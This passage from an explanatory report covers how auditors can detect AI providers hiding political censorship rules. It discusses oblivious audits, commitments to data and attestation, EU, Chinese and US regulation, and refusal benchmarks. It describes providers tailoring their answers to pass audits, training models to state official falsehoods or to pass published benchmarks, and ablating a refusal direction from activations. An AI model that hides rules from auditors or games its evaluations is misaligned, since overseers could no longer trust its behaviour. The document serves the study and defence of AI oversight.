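A provider that knows which answers an auditor will count can tailor those answers to pass the audit. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 decisions, split evenly between two groups of people, altering two decisions would hide a one-percentage-point difference in how the groups are treated. In August 2026 they proposed an "oblivious" audit, in which the provider never learns which answers count.

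The auditor and the provider agree on a long list of questions. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then picks some of the questions at random and retrieves their answers with a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval, which hides the selection from the provider. The auditor learns nothing about the other answers, so the provider reveals no more than in an ordinary audit.

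To catch a provider that altered answers across the whole list, the auditor includes some control questions whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it asked them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider altered m of n answers, the auditor has k control questions, and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a control question, then the chance of catching the provider is

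1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k.

The oblivious audit raises the auditor's chance of noticing deception by forcing the provider to alter a larger share of its answers. Godinot and colleagues tested it on a model that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. To hide half of the model's racial disparity, the provider would have to alter 5.6% of its answers (156 of 2,778), compared with 2.8% (39 of 1,389) without the oblivious audit. With 50 control questions, the auditor's chance of noticing rose from 68% to 90%. On a hate speech dataset with one very small group, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

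Retrieving an answer took between about a millisecond and four seconds, depending on the size of the database. However, Godinot and colleagues used small decision-tree models that gave yes-or-no answers on datasets of up to 81,000 rows. They expect the method to work for any kind of model, but they haven't tried it on a chatbot. A chatbot can word the same answer differently each time, so an auditor would need a rule for deciding when an answer differs from the control in more than wording.

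The provider also sees every question. The method hides which questions count but not their topics, so it suits a bias that affects many answers better than a rule about a single massacre. The enclave tests that hid the questions themselves look more useful for that rule.

| Check | What it can show | Main assumptions | Cost | Largest trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to data | The provider hasn't changed the file since that date | The provider commits before it has a reason to alter the data | Almost nothing | Works at any size |
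| Proof of training data | The declared data largely account for the weights | The auditor may see data, code and weights; no reinforcement learning | About 1.3% of training, plus some retraining | 1 billion parameters |
| Hardware attestation | The servers are running the audited weights and software | Trust in the chip maker | Servers with suitable chips | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, size undisclosed |
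| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | The answer came from the committed weights | Sound cryptography; a cooperative provider | Up to 15 minutes per run | 13 billion parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The weights came from the committed data | The same | About 15 minutes per step | 10 million parameters |
| Oblivious audit | The provider didn't tailor its answers to the auditor's selection | An agreed list of questions; some known answers | Up to about four seconds per answer | Small decision-tree models |

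Even the easiest of these checks would make the massacre rule hard to hide. The provider could deposit fingerprints of its guidelines and alignment data as it creates them, and attest to the weights and the prompt in use. The auditor could then search all the alignment data for the name of the place, and ask the model about the killings from an ordinary customer's account. These checks can't rule out a second, undeclared set of training examples. To detect one, the auditor would depend on behavioural tests and on employees who know that the examples exist.

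Even imperfect checks can deter lying. Choi and colleagues assume a provider that lies only if it expects to get away with it, so the size of the penalty matters as well as the chance of being caught. A provider with a 22% chance of being caught, facing the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover, would expect to lose about 0.7% of that turnover. Some companies might accept that risk to please a powerful government.

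## What if the provider is out of reach, or the state is the malicious actor?

Most checks on a dishonest provider depend on the provider's cooperation and on a government that will punish it for refusing. Ball and Hackemann write that the debate about oversight "has yet to provide answers" for cases where the provider operates beyond the effective reach of the law or the state is itself the malicious actor.

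If the provider is out of reach, the auditor has too little information, but a malicious state may have plenty and use it to check that its censorship works.

### When does EU law bind a foreign provider?

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers foreign providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. In its guidelines on these models, the European Commission (2025) counts offering a model through an API, a cloud service or a web chatbot, and uploading it to a public repository for download in the EU. The company that uploads the weights is the provider, not the site that hosts them. So DeepSeek seems to have at least some duties even if Europeans only download its models. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

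Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests, so the Office has someone within its jurisdiction to ask. But the representative's copy only describes the training and does not include the refusal examples or the annotators' instructions.

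Providers of free and open-source models don't need a representative and are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

A foreign provider can also clearly exclude the EU in its distribution terms. If a European company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, the European Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The publisher with the history tutor, for example, would have to document annotator guidelines it has never seen.

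Someone who modifies an existing model usually has no such duty. The guidelines suggest that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Training a model on a few thousand refusals uses a tiny fraction of that. A company could download an open model, train it to give the official death toll for the massacre in the earlier example, and offer the result in Europe without having to document the change as a provider would.

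Enforcing a decision against a foreign provider is harder than establishing jurisdiction over it. The Commission can fine a company, but collecting the fine is difficult if the company has no assets in the EU. It can order a provider to withdraw a model, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Italy's data protection authority faced a version of this problem in January 2025, when the companies behind DeepSeek told it that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The order could restrict the chatbot service, but not affect anyone running the weights on their own computer.

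### The national security exclusion

The Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for these purposes, but under the Act's wording the exemption depends on how a system is marketed or used.

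The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, which also refers only to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. A company that sells the same model to an army and to the public therefore still has to document the public version, but an auditor relying on the Act would have no claim to see the army's version.

Suppose a European security ministry asks a provider to make its public chatbot give the official death toll. People use the chatbot for homework and travel plans, so the exclusion doesn't cover it. But the Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched, and the ministry might use those powers to classify its request. The AI Office could then learn that the rule exists without learning who asked for it. It is uncertain how a court would resolve this.

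The Act doesn't reach a model that a foreign government offers only to its own population, because nobody has placed that model on the EU market.

### China's regulators already see the alignment policy

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, contain on paper much of what a supporter of transparency would want. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. Article 8 requires the labelling rules to be clear and specific. These rules include the annotators' instructions, which EU law doesn't name explicitly.

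The Measures combine these disclosures with a political standard. Article 4 requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Before launch, any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC recorded 238 completed filings in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia.

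The CAC can fine companies or shut them down, and it acts on what it learns. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the AI company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filtering of politically sensitive and pornographic material.

Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 account that the CAC requires each provider to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model should refuse. An official technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets much lower minimums of 2,000 test questions and 500 that the model should refuse. The larger figures may reflect what companies prepare in practice.

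The standard also limits refusals. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on the forbidden list but no more than 5% of those on a second list, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history. Providers therefore have a reason to train their models to give approved answers instead of refusing everything sensitive.

In our example, a Chinese-style regulator would do almost exactly what an independent auditor would. It would read the annotator guidelines and search the refusal data for the name of the place where the killings happened. But it would want to find the rule, and would demand changes if it didn't. It could use the auditor's other tools too. If fine-tuning revealed that the model still knew the historians' estimates, the regulator could order a stricter pre-training filter. Hardware attestation would confirm that the provider was running the censored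 weights.

### How much do Chinese models withhold?

Pan and Xu asked four models from China and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each up to 100 times. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on Chinese social media. The table shows how often some of the models refused to answer when asked in Chinese.

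| Model | Origin | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | China | 10% |
| Llama 2, uncensored version (2023) | United States | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | United States | 0% |

The answers the models did give were sometimes worse than refusals. DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

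Pan and Xu considered whether censored training text could, without any deliberate rule, explain the gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign models. If so, the models should have refused much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, whose tested version predates the Measures, refused least of the four.

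All this fits the view that regulation caused the refusals, but Pan and Xu are careful not to claim that it did. ChatGLM came out of academic research, which might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu's questions date from June 2023, so they don't cover later events, and today's models may behave differently.

### The American order on "woke AI"

In the United States, political requirements for models come mainly through federal purchasing. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which limits agencies to buying language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be nonpartisan and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan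 or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Vendors can comply with the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing system prompts, specifications, test results or similar documents. Under the order, officials should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued more detailed guidance in December 2025. At a minimum, agencies must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that want more can ask about system prompts, training steps that affect accuracy, tests for bias, and changes other companies have made. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

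The government argues that it is acting as a customer. In the order, it concedes that it should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but says it has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Its example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. The concern is reasonable, because a federal agency that uses a chatbot to answer the public's questions should know if the vendor has slanted it. If our provider hid its rule about the massacre, the model would violate both principles.

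Critics object to who decides what counts as ideology. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of a "dogma", and the officials who apply the neutrality rule answer to a president with strong views on it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued in 2025 that the order would push companies seeking federal contracts to fit their models to the administration's views and abandon work on reducing racial and gender bias. A company might also find it cheaper to change its model for all users than to maintain a separate version for the government. Ball and Hackemann describe the same incentive for companies that want access to the Chinese market.

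The two systems are still very different.

| | China's 2023 Measures | US order and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Companies selling language models to federal agencies |
| What officials can see | Data sources, labelling rules, how the algorithms work | Usage policies and model documentation; sometimes system prompts, training steps and bias tests |
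| Political standard | "Core socialist values" and bans on certain political content | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality, as officials interpret them |
| Penalty | No launch, fines or closure | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |
| What the public can use | Services that have completed the filing process | Any model, including those that agencies won't buy |

An American company can refuse the government's terms, give up its federal contracts and keep selling to everyone else, but a Chinese company that refuses can't offer its chatbot to the public. The American rules threaten users' access to information mainly if companies depend too heavily on federal contracts to refuse. In both countries, companies give the documents to officials, and neither system gives independent auditors the right to see them.

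### Foreign auditors, publication and the courts

One way to guard against a biased government is to use auditors from several countries. If Brazilian, German and Japanese teams read the same annotator guidelines, a government that wanted to suppress a finding would have to influence all three. The auditors might also notice different things, because a rule that looks normal in one country may look strange in another. But they would still need the files, and an authoritarian government can forbid its companies to share them and prosecute employees who do. This approach therefore suits countries where officials put pressure on companies but can't legally stop an outside audit.

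Publication would work against government pressure by letting the public see it. China's filings and the EU's technical documentation go to regulators, who keep them largely confidential. If China's refusal sets were public, historians could see which events the government wanted models to avoid. The government is unlikely to allow this, because publishing the sets would draw attention to the forbidden subjects. A democracy could require providers to publish any government request to change what a model tells the public, including the date and the agency responsible. It could also publish the documents that vendors give to purchasing officials. An official could still make a request by telephone and leave no record, but if the provider didn't publish the request, an employee who reported the call would be exposing a breach of the law.

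Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that independent courts already protect people in liberal democracies. They reply that this protection depends on a strong rule of law and on the state's willingness and technical ability to check that companies comply. They expect the US Constitution to prevent the government from ordering companies to censor their models, at least legally. A company that quietly agrees to an official's suggestion is a harder case, because it is neither obeying an order nor choosing its own slant, which the First Amendment may protect. Someone also has to bring a lawsuit, and a user who receives a false death toll has no reason to suspect there are grounds for one.

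### Testing without the provider's help

Anyone who can use a model can test it, even if the provider and its government refuse to cooperate. Ball and Hackemann therefore want better benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers.

A censorship benchmark usually pairs sensitive questions with similar harmless ones. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 sensitive topics, each described as a "social issue in China". For a baseline set, they left out the reference to China. Another design pairs events in different countries, such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown and the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. The tester can then calculate a simple score:

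difference = refusal rate on sensitive questions − refusal rate on matched questions.

A model scores near zero if it refuses everything controversial or if it answers everything. A high score means it treats the sensitive subjects differently.

Benchmarks for political bias are less settled. Many use a questionnaire designed to place people on a left-right scale, or score the model's answers on divisive issues. Ball and Hackemann complain that most of these cover a single country, a few subjects and only the left-right scale. A model could score exactly in the centre of that scale and still defend every act of whichever government is in power. Ball and Hackemann want benchmarks that cover politics worldwide, measure authoritarian tendencies and change as political issues change.

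### Changing only the country

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an especially careful version of the paired design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, which differed only in city names and the word for the government. They tested 72 requests per setting on four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American models and two smaller open-weight models.

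| Share of requests refused, in English | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution about politics can't explain the 62-point gap in the Chinese models, since the wording was otherwise identical. The similar results for foreign and invented places show that naming a city doesn't cause the gap either. In one example, Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and recommended official channels.

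Liu and colleagues also varied whether the request supported or opposed the government, and whether it involved organising people. The Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in the government's favour, compared with 41.7% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. This matches earlier research on Chinese internet censorship, which found that censors worry more about collective action than about criticism.

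When Liu and colleagues asked the four models in Chinese to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three did so without refusing. Those three correctly labelled 95.2% of the criticism as not mobilising anyone, so they were refusing some criticism that they could distinguish from organising.

Testing in Chinese reduced the refusal gap between China and foreign countries by about 42 percentage points, but the models didn't necessarily become that much more helpful. In Chinese, 23% of their political answers avoided the task without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. When Liu and colleagues counted these evasions as failures to help, the gap in Chinese grew but remained smaller than in English. An auditor who counted only refusals would have underestimated how often the models failed to help.

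A cruder comparison by the same researchers gave a much weaker result. They tested whether Chinese models, relative to American models, refused harmful political requests more than other harmful requests. They estimated a difference of 18.4 points, but it was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out two of the more permissive American models. Comparing a model with itself is much more informative than comparing average refusal rates between countries.

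### When a model answers but slants

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared successive Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model answered 16 pointed questions in Chinese about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. Another AI scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (Communist Party propaganda).

| Model | Release | Refused | Average score of the other answers |
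|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 (two sizes) | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

A benchmark that counted only refusals would have rated the newest models as completely open. A rule that penalises both wrong answers and excessive refusals would be expected to produce this pattern, but Frank's data can't show that the Chinese standard caused it. The numbers are also very small, and the AI judges in a related test flagged political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. The scores for slant have better support. Human reviewers found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to Chinese-language questions, and two reviewers largely agreed about which answers contained it. But they rated 88% of the answers from GLM-4-9B, another Chinese model, as accurate and found no propaganda in them, so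 a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing it.

Frank also shows that a small benchmark can be badly misleading. In a first test with eight sensitive questions and eight matched ones, the refusal rates of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on the two sets differed by 88 percentage points. With 32 questions in each set, the difference fell to 9 points. Baidu's Ernie refused the Western questions more often in the first test, but in the larger test it refused the Chinese ones more often, by 74 points. With eight questions, a single changed answer moves the refusal rate by 12.5 points.

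### Why these tests can't show intent

Suppose our model refuses to discuss the massacre but readily discusses a similar one abroad. A benchmark can establish that difference with high confidence. But the cause may be censored web text instead of a written rule, or general safety training that made the model avoid anything resembling a dangerous subject. Liu and colleagues consider these explanations for the Chinese models' refusals of mild criticism, along with excessive caution by companies unsure what the regulator will punish, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

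For example, the American models in the same study refused 22.9% of requests set in China and almost none of the others, although no American law requires this. They may have learned to refuse these requests from censored text. They may also have refused because organising a petition in China could put the user in danger, which would be a much better reason.

Some refusals only reflect ignorance. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested what models from several countries say about political figures. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, which looks like domestic censorship, but the scoring sometimes counted a response as a refusal when the model had only said it didn't know the person.

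Testers can look for signs of where a block comes from. DeepSeek's API sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which points to a filter outside the model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1-70B, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, had stopped reasoning almost immediately in 96% of its refusals. But when the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. Empty reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does little to cause the refusals. Neither sign can show who ordered a rule or why.

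### Why a clean result doesn't prove a clean model

If an auditor asks n questions drawn at random from what users ask, and none of the answers is slanted, the true rate p of slanted answers could still be above zero. The auditor can be 95% confident that p is below the value that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is about 3/n.

If auditors check 3,000 of a chatbot's answers and find none slanted, up to one answer in 1,000 could still be slanted. If the chatbot answers a million questions a day, that could mean 1,000 slanted answers a day, and they could all be about the same massacre.

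Real benchmarks give weaker assurance than this, because people write the questions about subjects they already suspect. A list of events censored in China won't reveal a rule written for another government. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* crawls a model for topics it refuses, which reduces the dependence on such a list but would probably still miss a backdoor. A provider can also train its model to pass a published benchmark, and the provider sees even secret questions as soon as someone asks them.

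The results may not apply to the provider's other models either. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 tended to censor and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the same company. V3 gave a stock answer praising China to 12.92% of them and refused 0.48%. An auditor who had tested only V3 would have greatly underestimated the censorship in R1.

### Studying open weights

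Researchers who download a model can study its internals as well as question it, and neither the provider nor its government can easily stop them. Frank compared the activations of several open-weight models on politically sensitive and ordinary questions, and found the direction in which they differed most consistently. When he removed that component of the activations while the models answered, they stopped refusing.

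Frank argues that most of the models had kept the facts and learned a separate policy about when to state them. There is stronger evidence that the change stopped refusals than that it produced accurate answers. Across three models, human raters judged 17 of 32 answers accurate after the change, compared with 15 of 32 before it. A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but began to make things up, such as replacing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Frank thinks the model's knowledge of the events was entangled with the censorship. If our model gave a nonsensical answer after such an intervention, the auditor couldn't conclude that a pre-training filter had removed the facts.

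His results also show a risk in the white-box test for political pandering described earlier, which relies on a small classifier. Frank's classifiers separated political from ordinary questions perfectly, but they also did so when he shuffled the labels. He had only 48 questions and thousands of numbers describing each, so some pattern always fitted. Only a test on questions left out of training showed a real difference. An auditor who skips that test could accuse any model of tracking its users' politics.

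Auditors also can't learn anything from open weights about filters that the provider adds to its own service, and a company can keep its next model closed. Most of the leading American models are already closed, so this method works better on many Chinese models than on ChatGPT or Claude.

### Choosing another model

Ball and Hackemann doubt that any model can be completely neutral, so they want users to have several to choose from, as newspaper readers do. This remedy doesn't require anyone to prove intent. A student who asks three models about the massacre and gets two different death tolls knows to look further.

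But having more companies to choose from does little to help if their models omit the same information. This can happen because many models learn from the same web pages, including pages that a government has censored. Fortune (2026) describes tests of ten commercial models by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. From Australia, the Board asked identical political questions about five countries with restrictive speech laws, such as Thailand and Turkey, and five more permissive ones. It found that American models sometimes behaved as if the speech restrictions of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere, a problem it calls "censorship-by-proxy".

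Users also may not know which model they are using. Pan and Xu point out that foreign companies can accidentally spread Chinese censorship by building products on Chinese models. They cite concerns about GeoGPT, a Qwen-based chatbot for geologists. A rule requiring products to name their underlying model would let users compare models properly and would need no cooperation from the original provider.

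A government can also block foreign models. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so the people most affected by its rules can't easily compare a domestic model's answers with a foreign model's. Testers abroad can document what the domestic models withhold, but they still need a way to get their findings to those people.
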